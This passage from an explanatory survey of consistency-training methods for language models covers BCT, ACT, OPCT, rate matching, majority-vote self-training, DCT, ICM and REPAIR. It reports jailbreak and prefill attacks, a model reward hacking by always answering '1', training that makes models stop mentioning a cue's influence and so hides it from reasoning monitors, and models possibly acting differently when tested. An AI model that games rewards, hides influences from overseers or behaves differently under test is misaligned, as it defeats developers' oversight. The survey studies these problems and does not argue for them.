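The training had almost no effect when the prompt contained no misleading text to ignore. Swapping two options changed the model's answers nearly as often as before. The researchers also gave the model ten rewordings of each question and measured the spread of its answers in bits, where 0 means that all ten agree. The spread was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control training. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower spread was possible. BCT therefore transferred to other cues but not to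 rewording, which is a closely related kind of consistency. The model also learned to ignore too much, and its accuracy on tasks that require repeating a user's mistake fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

### Matching activations instead of words

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first tested whether activations explain sycophancy. They copied the activations from a plain prompt into the model's run on the altered prompt. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

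Their new method, ACT, trains the model to produce the plain prompt's activations without any copying. Its loss is

loss = average over t and l of ‖hₜₗ(altered prompt) − h⁰ₜₗ(plain prompt)‖²

where hₜₗ stands for the activations at token t and layer l. The original weights produce h⁰, which stays fixed during training. The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training at every position made the model behave erratically. The loss doesn't include the model's response at all.

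Irpan and colleagues compared both methods with two baselines. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour its response to the plain prompt over its response to the altered one. The other was ordinary fine-tuning on responses from older models. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The first two columns of figures come from models trained against sycophancy, and the last two from separate models trained against jailbreaks.

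| Method | Avoids the user's wrong answer | Correct on plain questions | Complies with jailbroken harmful requests | Answers harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| Older models' responses | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |

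BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, including some kinds that were not in the training data, but it also made the model decline about a quarter of harmless requests. Milder settings reduced helpfulness less but also gave less protection. ACT preserved more helpfulness than BCT but stopped far fewer jailbreaks. ACT's effect on sycophancy was within the margin of error for Gemini, although on four Gemma models both methods raised the score by about 10 to 15 points with little change in accuracy.

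Before training against jailbreaks, the researchers kept only cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. They warn that without this filter, the same method could make a model consistently unsafe.

BCT and ACT also changed the model's internals in different ways. While training Gemma 3 4B with each method, Irpan and colleagues tracked the other method's loss. Under BCT, the activations for the plain and altered prompts moved further apart, even as the answers became more alike. Under ACT, the activations moved closer together, but BCT's loss hardly fell. One possible explanation is that a model trained with BCT still registers the cue and compensates for it later. The two methods gave similar results on sycophancy but very different ones on jailbreaks.

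### Whether the training memorises surface forms

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that BCT tends to make a model memorise the surface forms of its training data. BCT collects its target responses once, before training starts, so the model trains only on responses from the original weights. When the trained model is used, it has to continue its own text, which may begin in ways that no target response did.

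Their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), uses fresh responses throughout. At each step, the model in training responds to the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the original model receives the plain prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. The difference for token yₜ is

δₜ = log p(yₜ | altered prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log q(yₜ | plain prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

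where p belongs to the model in training and q to the frozen copy. Training lowers the average difference, which estimates the same kind of divergence as in posterior regularisation. In the divisor example, the model writes 14 with probability 0.6 after the user's suggestion, and the frozen copy would have written it with probability 0.1. The difference is log 6, or about 1.8, so training makes 14 less likely.

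Across three models, answers matched the user's wrong suggestion 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. The test used new questions and wordings, but the cue was still a user's suggestion, so the result provides little evidence about whether the training transfers to other relations. In one remaining failure after BCT, a user told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, that a leading expert blamed saturated fat for lung cancer. The model identified the correct answer, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, in its reasoning but then went along with the expert.

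BCT and OPCT both stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set of new jailbreaks, but a test with an adaptive attacker is more relevant to the charge of memorisation. The researchers trained a separate model to attack each defended model and tested that attacker on harmful requests it had not trained on. According to the detailed results, about 5% of attacks succeeded against BCT and almost none against OPCT, compared with 97% against undefended models.

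The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of this advantage. Its abstract reports an average defence rate of 87% for BCT, which would mean that 13% of attacks succeeded, but its introduction reports that the attacker broke 87% of the behaviours. OPCT does better than BCT in every version of the figures, but by very different margins.

OPCT also did less damage to the models' other abilities. After BCT against jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, scored below 10% on all three tests of general ability. Irpan and colleagues saw nothing so severe, but they made only one pass over their data, whereas Han and colleagues ran BCT for five to nine passes over data built from only 100 harmful requests. OPCT made 5 to 18 passes over its data without a similar collapse, which counts in its favour. However, it used a learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) ten times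 lower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fresh responses.

Han and colleagues found some transfer between topics in an experiment that trained models to mention safety hazards without a reminder. The frozen copy received a relevant fact, for example that whole cherry tomatoes are dangerous for children under two, and the model in training did not. On topics that were not in the training, OPCT did better than ordinary fine-tuning for two models and about as well for a third.

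The model in Chua and colleagues' experiment resisted cues it hadn't been trained on, so it had done more than memorise surface forms. But its training generalised only partly. The model gained much less when all its training suggestions had the same wording, and it didn't become more consistent across rewordings.

### Other internal targets and transfer between failures

Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. ACT matches the residual stream, the activations that carry the results of both blocks from layer to layer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested two other targets. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how strongly each token draws on the others, and MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches activations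 inside the MLP block.

Both new methods reduced sycophancy much more than BCT did on average across five models. But methods that match internal states did badly on other failures. In a prefill attack, for example, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response so that the model will continue from them. BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks. Gautam and colleagues explain that matching activations within the prompt cannot help, because the added words come after the prompt and leave its activations unchanged.

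BCT also worked better against the distressed-sounding text that Gemma models produce when users repeatedly reject their answers. All three internal methods made this behaviour worse.

A prompt full of biographical facts can lead a model to answer as if it were the person described. One experiment tested whether training a model against this failure with one person transfers to others. It trained Gemma 3 27B to ignore such facts about Hitler, then tested it on 44 figures, 43 of them absent from the training. After BCT or MLPCT, the model didn't adopt any of the identities. But after MLPCT, it also gave worse responses when the figure was harmless, so it had lost some useful sensitivity to its prompt.

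Gautam and colleagues then took three models, each trained against one failure, and tested them on four failures. Lower numbers are better. Sycophancy is measured relative to the untrained model, frustration is an average score out of 10, and the prefill column shows how much the attack increases compliance with harmful requests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill effect |
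|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Against frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against jailbreaks cut sycophancy by more than half, although the training data contained no sycophantic prompts. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to resist confident but misleading context, which both failures involve. But the same training did not improve the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Irpan and colleagues had used BCT to cut jailbreak success from 76.4% to 11.0% on a model of the same family and size.

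The table doesn't include a model fine-tuned without a consistency objective. That control mattered in Chua and colleagues' experiment, and it might matter here too, because all three trained models resisted prefill attacks better than the untrained one.

The worst result came from training against frustration, which raised jailbreak success from 0.49 to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure. That is appropriate when a user rejects its answer, but not when a request is harmful. If the training had given the model a single set of preferences that included avoiding harm, practice at staying calm should not have made it more willing to help with harmful requests. The result looks more like a habit that spread to situations where it was inappropriate.

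The researchers also looked for a shared internal cause by measuring how each method changed the average activations of Gemma 3 4B on 300 prompts with misleading suggestions. ACT, AttCT and MLPCT shifted the activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different one. Copying activations at a single middle layer from a model trained with an internal method into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where the original had followed the suggestion.

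Changing the activations changed the answers, which shows that several training methods can reduce one failure through a common pathway. Unified preferences would require a common cause behind choices in unrelated tasks, which this result doesn't show.

### Equal treatment of opposing political topics

Some pairs of prompts include no plain version whose answer the model can be trained to copy. For example, a request to defend a left-wing policy is not a distorted version of a request to defend its right-wing counterpart, or the reverse. Political consistency training, a 2026 method, uses reinforcement learning to make a model treat both requests in such a pair alike. Its developers found that language models often treat them unequally in subtle ways, which they call covert political bias.

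The training covers two kinds of symmetry. Sentiment consistency concerns rhetoric and framing, while helpfulness consistency concerns depth of answers and how fully the model engages. The developers report that training substantially reduced covert bias, preserved overall helpfulness and carried over to held-out benchmarks.

Success on new tests of bias does not show that the training transfers to another relation, such as transitivity. A reward for symmetry also doesn't determine what the answers say, so a model could praise both sides, criticise both or write something bland about each. It could even describe two policies equally warmly but choose the same one every time it had to pick, a preference that only a test of its choices would reveal.

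### Why a model may stop mentioning the cue

BCT can teach a model to hide the influence of a cue, because its training targets come from prompts without the cue and so never mention it. Suppose the model in the divisor example mentions the user's suggestion of 14 and correctly explains that 14 does not divide 21. The loss penalises the mention of the suggestion, even though the reasoning is correct. It also penalises a model that says it chose 14 because the user suggested it. Not mentioning the suggestion lowers the loss whether or not the suggestion still affects the answer. If it does, anyone monitoring the model's reasoning loses a useful warning of that influence.

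Chua and colleagues saw little sign of this. Of the GPT-3.5 responses that went along with a user's suggestion, only 4% mentioned the suggestion before training and none did afterwards, so the rate had little room to fall.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers trained both models to ignore arguments for wrong answers, then tested them on very hard questions with that cue and five others. When a cue had switched the answer to the suggested option, models trained with BCT mentioned the cue substantially less often, even if training hadn't included that kind of cue. The measure counts even indirect references, so it probably overstates how often a monitor who didn't know about the cue would have noticed it.

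The researchers' alternative, rate matching, compares how often a behaviour occurs with and without the cue. The model answers each question many times under both conditions, and a simple check records whether each answer matches the suggestion. In the divisor example, the answer 14 is more common with the suggestion, so each answer of 14 after the suggestion earns a negative reward and each other answer earns a positive one. The rewards are proportional to the gap between the two rates. The wording of the response doesn't directly affect the reward.

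Rate matching reduced the influence of the trained cue less than BCT did. On the five untrained cues, it did as well as BCT for Llama and better for gpt-oss-20b, which BCT had made more vulnerable to one of them. The models kept mentioning the cues about as often as before, except for gpt-oss-20b with the trained cue. Rate matching used about four times as much computation as BCT. Rewarding outcomes can change the reasoning indirectly, so the method doesn't guarantee that models will be open about the cues' influence.

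OPCT may share BCT's problem, because its frozen copy never receives the cue and would give a low probability to words that refer to it. Han and colleagues did not report how often their models mentioned the cue before and after training, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

In principle, a developer could also use rate matching to protect an agent from suggestions without closing a deliberate gap in its preferences. A reward for plain agreement would turn a nearly even choice between early and late shutdown into a firm preference. With rate matching, an agent that chooses each option half the time on the plain prompt would have a target of 50% on the altered prompt too.

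The researchers behind rate matching also propose using it to make a model behave the same in tests as in ordinary use. They are cautious about adding it to the training of released models, because a model might learn to appear consistent only on prompts that resemble its training and tests. For now, they recommend keeping a separately trained copy for comparison. If the copy and the released model behave differently in a safety test, the released model may be responding to signs that it is being tested.

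### Circular preferences that survive the training

Training a model to ignore a cue can leave circular preferences in place. The earlier model that chose among the parrot, the kayak and the bicycle gave circular answers 44% of the time. If a developer used BCT to make it ignore users' suggestions about which to choose, and the training worked perfectly, the model would give the same answers with a suggestion as it did without one, so its answers would be circular just as often.

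Some versions of BCT would make the circles more common. For their BCT baseline for sycophancy, Han and colleagues used only the model's most likely response to each plain question as the training target. In the toy example, these responses form a circle, so a model that learned them perfectly would give circular answers every time a user made a suggestion.

Unified preferences require some resistance to irrelevant cues, since a ranking that changes with each user's opinion predicts little about a model's choices. But the experiments with BCT, ACT, OPCT and rate matching scored factual answers, refusals and other responses to prompts, which don't show whether a model has one ranking of outcomes. Researchers could easily check this by asking a model to compare many pairs of outcomes before and after the training and counting the cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

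## Experiments that train on answers the model already agrees on

BCT takes its training target from a version of the prompt without the misleading cue. Other methods leave the prompt unchanged, sample many responses to it and train the model towards the answer most of them share. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, because researchers can check the answers afterwards to see whether a more consistent model is also more accurate.

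### From voting to training

Researchers first used agreement between samples to get better answers from an already trained model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes prompting the model to reason step by step, sampling several lines of reasoning, and choosing the most common final answer. This needs no further training or labelled data, but it requires many samples for every question. It works when wrong solutions rarely end in the same answer.

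Training on the majority answer can teach the model to reach it in one attempt. The majority answer serves as a pseudo-label, a training target that comes from a model instead of a person or a ground-truth source. In the simplest version, each response y earns the reward

r(y) = 1 if its answer matches the majority answer, and 0 if it does not

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving 12 six times and 15 four times. Each response ending in 12 gets a reward of 1, and each ending in 15 gets 0. The rewards are the same even if the correct answer is 15.

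*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same question. If six of ten responses end in 12, each of those six scores 1 − 5/9, or about 0.44, while a response ending in 15 scores 0 − 6/9, or about −0.67. Training on these scores makes 12 more likely, so the next vote will probably be more lopsided. Once all ten responses agree, every score is zero and training on the question no longer changes the model.

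Taking more samples makes the pseudo-label more stable, but doesn't correct it when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the correct answer is 15 but the model answers 12 with probability 0.6 and 15 otherwise, 12 wins an outright majority in 63% of votes with ten samples and in more than 90% with 64.

### How much accuracy the vote can add

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, paired the most common answer to each problem with the least common one and used a form of DPO to make the model favour the first. Each pair has a weight

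w = (votes for the most common answer − votes for the least common answer) / number of samples

The six-to-four vote would have a weight of 0.2, and a nine-to-one vote would have 0.8. In the first round, the researchers sampled eight responses to each mathematics problem and dropped the problem if no answer won at least half the votes. They then repeated the process with the trained model, a stricter threshold and some extra problems written by another model.

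Two rounds of training raised the accuracy of Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A similar method that used the correct answers reached 64.3%. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 14.5% to 19.7%, compared with 20.3% for training on correct answers. A majority vote over eight responses from the untrained model scored only 51.8% on GSM8K, so the trained model had learned to do more than reproduce that vote in a single attempt.

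The threshold mattered because answers with large majorities were more often right, but few problems had such answers. On MATH, accuracy after one round of training was 15.4% when an answer needed a tenth of the votes, 17.4% when it needed half and 14.8% when it needed seven tenths. The strictest setting left fewer than 700 pairs to train on.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) extends this approach with test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves, without the answers, and takes a new vote at every training step. Each vote uses 64 responses, of which 32 also serve as training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a 500-problem sample of MATH. On MATH, its progress was close to that of a model trained on the correct answers to the same questions. Training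 on one benchmark also improved scores on others, so the model hadn't just settled on an answer to each test question.

The other results were less impressive. Llama 3.1 8B went from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to 0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to finish its answers within the 3,072-token limit, rather than from getting better at mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH and 22.3% on the hardest, a suspiciously small gap. Training raised these scores to 71.2% and 39.2%, and cut the average response at the easiest level from 2,339 tokens to 624.

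Zuo and colleagues also explain how training can work when the vote is usually wrong. On AIME, the initial vote picked the correct answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 20, two of ten responses say 12, and the other eight give eight different wrong answers. The pseudo-label, 12, is wrong, but the other eight responses are also wrong and correctly earn 0. The untrained model's answers were about this scattered, and the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total.

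The 92% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every response that earns a 1 is wrong too, and training reinforces only that wrong answer. In the six-to-four example, if 15 is correct, all ten rewards are wrong. The method therefore tolerates scattered errors much better than an error that most of the samples share.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

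Shafayat and colleagues used the same reward, with 32 responses per question, but trained on larger sets of problems and tested on new ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH or on past AIME problems, it did about as well as a model trained with correct answers. The third training set, DAPO, is harder and contains 17,398 problems. When they trained on DAPO, accuracy rose at the usual rate for the first 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained with correct answers kept improving.

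Accuracy collapsed at the same time as the reward suddenly jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a few incoherent tokens and then the final answer 1. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always answers 1 always agrees with the majority. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing the task. A developer who tracked only agreement would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

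The DAPO result shows that using the model's own majority vote doesn't reliably mitigate reward hacking, although Zuo and colleagues suggest that it does. The training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, but its weight was only 0.001. Longer training on MATH and training the larger Qwen3-14B on DAPO also led to collapse.

The size of the training set may explain the difference. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a model that trains on them repeatedly soon settles on one answer to each, and the rewards then stop changing the model. A large set keeps supplying questions that the model still answers inconsistently. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that this pushes the model towards a shortcut that works for every question.

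One of the three remedies they tested was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set, and 1% of DAPO was enough to find that point. Another was to take the vote once, using the original model, and keep those pseudo-labels fixed. The model then earns little reward by always answering 1, because few of the stored answers are 1. Fixed labels kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy as the original method at its peak. This seems to conflict with Zuo and colleagues' view that repeated voting is an important reason for their gains, though the two teams trained on very different amounts of data.

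The last remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. The researchers could select these problems without correct answers, by how many of the model's answers matched the majority. Accuracy held up through three passes over the data. Agreement was already about 90% early in training, so a shortcut could not raise it much. The researchers caution that longer training could still cause a collapse.

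Later work has mostly tried to make the pseudo-labels more reliable. *MS-TTRL* (2026) lists methods that estimate uncertainty, filter out low-confidence votes or adjust training as it proceeds, and notes that most still depend on how often the model produces an answer. A confidence filter can remove an answer that wins only six votes in ten, but it would keep a wrong answer that wins nine. *SelectTTRL* (2026) chooses which problems to train on, mainly to save computation.

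According to *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the result of training a model on answers it already agrees on depends strongly on the questions in the test data, because training reinforces whatever the model already predicts consistently. That could include a fault the model had from the start.

### Following implications and contradictions

A vote compares repeated answers to one question, so it cannot detect a contradiction between two different claims. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) addresses such contradictions by having the model work out what its own statements imply.

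Deductive Closure Training (DCT) starts with a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes some statements that follow from the seed and others that contradict it, then estimates the probability that each statement is true. The method considers every way of marking the statements true or false and discards those that break a logical link. From the rest, it picks the one that gives the highest value of

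p(t₀) · p(t₁) · … · p(tₙ)

where p(tⱼ) is the probability the model gives to the mark on statement j, and t₀ is the mark on the seed. The model then trains on the statements marked true. For fact-checking, it also trains on examples that correctly label the others as false.

One of the paper's seeds is the claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom. Suppose the model gives this a 60% chance of being true. It gives 30% to an implication, that the UK is famous for country music, and 90% to a contradiction, that country music originated in the United States. If the seed is marked true, the implication must be marked true and the contradiction false, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. If the seed is marked false, each of the other two claims can be marked true or false. The highest product comes from marking the implication false and the contradiction true, which gives 0.4 ×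 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252. DCT therefore marks the seed false, although the model would have called it true when judging it alone.

The same calculation can overturn a true statement if the model is confidently wrong about its consequences. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified form of DCT helps if the seeds are usually correct and a correct seed makes the right answer to a related question sufficiently more likely. If at least 80% of the seeds are correct, a correct seed has to raise that probability by a quarter on average, say from 40% to 50%. If only half are guaranteed to be correct, a correct seed has to double the probability on average.

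The experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5% with seeds the model wrote itself. Without the step that selects a consistent set, accuracy reached only 77.5%.

Another test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims false can be calculated from the published accuracy figures.

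| Training | Called both true | Called both false | Judged both correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| Contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% |
| Implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

Full DCT made the model much less likely to accept both claims, but training on the seeds alone, with no implications or contradictions, worked almost as well. The model also rejected both claims more often after every kind of training. Rejecting two claims about where someone grew up isn't contradictory, so this counts as more coherent, even though the model gets one of them wrong. Some of the improvement in coherence therefore came from the model answering "false" more often.

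Tests with new facts give better evidence that agreement can spread along logical links. After learning who someone's mother is, language models often cannot name the mother's child. After ordinary fine-tuning on such facts, Llama-2-7B answered 2.2% of the reversed questions correctly. DCT raised this to 48.3%, but accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. The gains were much smaller for facts that link a person to a description. In one direction, DCT reached 10.7%, while a rival method that trained the model on its own continuations of the new text reached 27.0%.

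Another benchmark asks questions that combine a new fact with something the model already knows. For example, if country music came from the UK, it came from the same country as the steam train. With ten new facts, a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning answered 0.7% of these questions correctly, and one trained with a version of DCT answered 30.0%. With a thousand facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%.

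In these tests, DCT extended new facts to conclusions that ordinary fine-tuning didn't reach. But DCT writes out implications and trains on them, so some of the test facts may have appeared in the training data in another form. The results don't show that the model would draw kinds of conclusions it hadn't been trained to draw. The method also followed only one layer of implications.

Pres and colleagues compare DCT to a single round of posterior regularisation. DCT keeps only the most probable consistent set, whereas posterior regularisation weights all the consistent sets by their probability. Neither method checks the sets against facts about the world. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use DCT to train a model on false but logically consistent claims, which would make the model a better tool for misinformation.

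### Searching for labels that predict one another

DCT works outward from one statement at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for agreement across a whole dataset. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels the data using only a pretrained model, one that has learned from text but has had no further training to be an assistant. The model then trains on those labels. The score for a set of labels is

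U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model could guess each label from the others, which suggests that they all follow one concept. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to guess, so the second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a mathematics problem as correct.

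Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds others one at a time. For each new example, it picks the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, then repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, so that it can recover from early mistakes. The probability of keeping a change that lowers the score shrinks as the search continues.

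With Llama 3 models, ICM matched training on correct labels for judging solutions to school mathematics problems. For judging claims about common misconceptions, it matched that training with the 70-billion-parameter model but fell somewhat short with the 8-billion-parameter model. The third task was to judge which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, and ICM beat training on crowdworkers' labels when the researchers compared both with the majority view of four people.

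In another task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, as high as with correct labels. The researchers estimated human accuracy at 60%, and the human labels were perfectly consistent but often wrong.

Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, also tried ICM on a commercial model. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and trained a reward model, which scores responses, on those labels. They used its scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. These evaluation scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they show how well the assistant met a standard that Anthropic already used.

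ICM failed when the pretrained model had no reason to connect the task with the intended concept. The researchers imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs in which the poem that mentioned the word "sun" always counted as better. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

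That failure resembles the one in which probes tracked "Banana" instead of the tone of a film review. In both cases, the search for consistency depended on what was already prominent in the model, and the intended concept was not prominent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this dependence. It describes ICM and related methods as favouring behaviour that is jointly likely under the pretrained model, and justifies this by treating that model as the best available approximation to the process that produced its data. This gives good reason to expect the methods to help with mathematics and common facts, which the data cover well, but much less reason to expect them to recover what a particular developer wants.

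### From answers to preferences

These studies concern beliefs and answers, not goals. They measure whether a model solves a problem, accepts a claim or gives the right label. Even the assistant trained with ICM was scored on its responses, and nobody tested whether it acted to bring about outcomes it preferred.

The same methods could affect preferences quite differently. Training on the majority answer to each comparison would lock in the earlier circle of preferences among the parrot (A), the kayak (B) and the bicycle (C).

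A method like DCT would remove the circle if it had a rule linking the three comparisons. The most probable consistent set is A over B, B over C and A over C. Training on that set would push the original 60% preference for C over A towards zero, whereas conditioning cut it only to 30%. In the mathematics experiments, researchers discovered the collapse by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, but here they would notice the change only if they had decided beforehand that the model should prefer C to A.

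## Experiments that train consistent preferences and conduct that matches stated principles

Developers can remove circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) from a dataset before training a model on it. Liu, Guo and colleagues do this in *Aligning with Logic* (2024) with a method called REPAIR, which replaces conflicting comparisons with a single ranking. Other researchers have trained models towards particular preferences, or trained a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour to match.

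### One ranking from conflicting comparisons

REPAIR gives each item a score based on the comparisons it appears in:

score = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

It ranks the items by score and writes out every comparison that the ranking implies, listing each pair in both orders. The model then trains on these comparisons instead of the original ones.

The earlier choices between the parrot, the kayak and the bicycle show what this does to a circle. With ten answers per pair in the model's original proportions, the parrot wins 13 of its 20 comparisons, the kayak 9 and the bicycle 8. Their scores are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, so REPAIR ranks the parrot first and the bicycle last. Every new comparison between the parrot and the bicycle then favours the parrot, although the model originally chose the bicycle six times out of ten. Conditioning and DCT produce the same unrequested reversal. With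 only one answer per pair, the circle would give all three items a score of zero, leaving no ranking to train on.

Other ways of estimating the ranking can add preferences that the data don't contain. Suppose A beats B and A beats C, and nobody has compared B with C. REPAIR's score leaves B and C tied. Elo, the chess rating system, updates its ratings after each result, so whichever of B and C lost to A first ends up ranked lower. A developer who used Elo here would train a preference that came only from the order of the data.

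In these experiments, the model judges which summary of a text is better, which document found by a search engine is more relevant, or which event in a story happened later. It can make these judgements consistently without preferring any state of the world to another, so the results concern its judgement and not its goals.

### What REPAIR improved

Liu and colleagues define three measures of consistency. Transitivity is the share of randomly chosen sets of items, here five per set, in which the model's choices contain no cycle. Order-invariance, which they call commutativity, is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same item when their order is swapped. Negation invariance is the share of pairs for which the model picks the other item when asked which is worse instead of which is better.

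Random answers would score 50% on the last two measures and, with five items, would be transitive 11.7% of the time. K items have K(K−1)/2 pairs, so five items have ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns of answers, of which 120 are transitive, one for each ranking. The paper mistakenly counts 2^K patterns for K items, which for five items gives 32, fewer than the number of rankings.

A model can score high on transitivity and still have a serious fault, which is that its choices depend on the order in which items are presented. The paper's procedure for finding circular preferences uses each pair in one order only, so a model that always picked the first item would be perfectly transitive but have an order-invariance of zero. Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, had a transitivity of 95.1% when judging summaries but an order-invariance of 59.9%.

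The researchers tested REPAIR on a dataset of people's comparisons between summaries. These comparisons were already 98.4% transitive, so the researchers reversed 10% of them at random, which lowered transitivity to 87.6%. REPAIR turned the 14,800 noisy comparisons into 30,900 consistent ones. Another version added the same comparisons with the question reversed. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each dataset and tested it on 200 new cases.

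| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Order-invariance | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| REPAIR with reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the noisy comparisons alone produced most of the improvement: 10.8 of the 14.3 points that REPAIR gained in transitivity, and 18.2 of the 21 points it gained in order-invariance. Nine in ten of the noisy labels still matched people's original labels, so the model could learn a fairly stable standard from them despite the contradictions.

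The repair's own contribution is hard to determine. With the same noisy comparisons, order-invariance was 88.4% in the table but only 79.6% in a follow-up experiment. That 8.8-point difference is larger than the 2.8 points REPAIR added in the main experiment. The follow-up also limited REPAIR to as many comparisons as the noisy dataset had. In that test, transitivity rose from 92.4% to 96.3% with REPAIR and order-invariance from 79.6% to 88.9%, while agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%.

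REPAIR also raised both measures by nearly five points on a set of search results labeled by GPT-3.5 instead of people. So the direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size is not.

Reversed questions test whether the training transfers to a relation it didn't cover. A model with one ranking of the summaries should be able to name the worse of two as easily as the better. But negation invariance fell slightly after training on a consistent ranking, and improved only when the training data included reversed questions. The model had learned to answer "which is better?" more consistently without applying the same ranking to "which is worse?".

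The trained models also answered without reasoning first. When Liu and colleagues asked ten models without this training to reason step by step about summaries, all ten became less transitive, and Llama 3 8B's transitivity fell from 91.0% to 65.0%. They suggest that models may apply a different standard to each comparison when they reason. A ranking learned from direct answers might therefore not stay consistent when a model reasons before choosing.

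### Preferences from a simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues used a method they call utility control to train a model's preferences about outcomes in the world, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty or a national carbon tax in the United States. The developer chooses whose preferences the model should have, whereas a rule against circular preferences leaves open what the model prefers.

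They chose a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate on a public question, and simulated it with Llama 3.3 70B. For each question, that model played six citizens with profiles based on US census data, including their age, job, income and state. The researchers assigned each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans at random. Each citizen voted for one of two outcomes, and the votes became the training target for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B:

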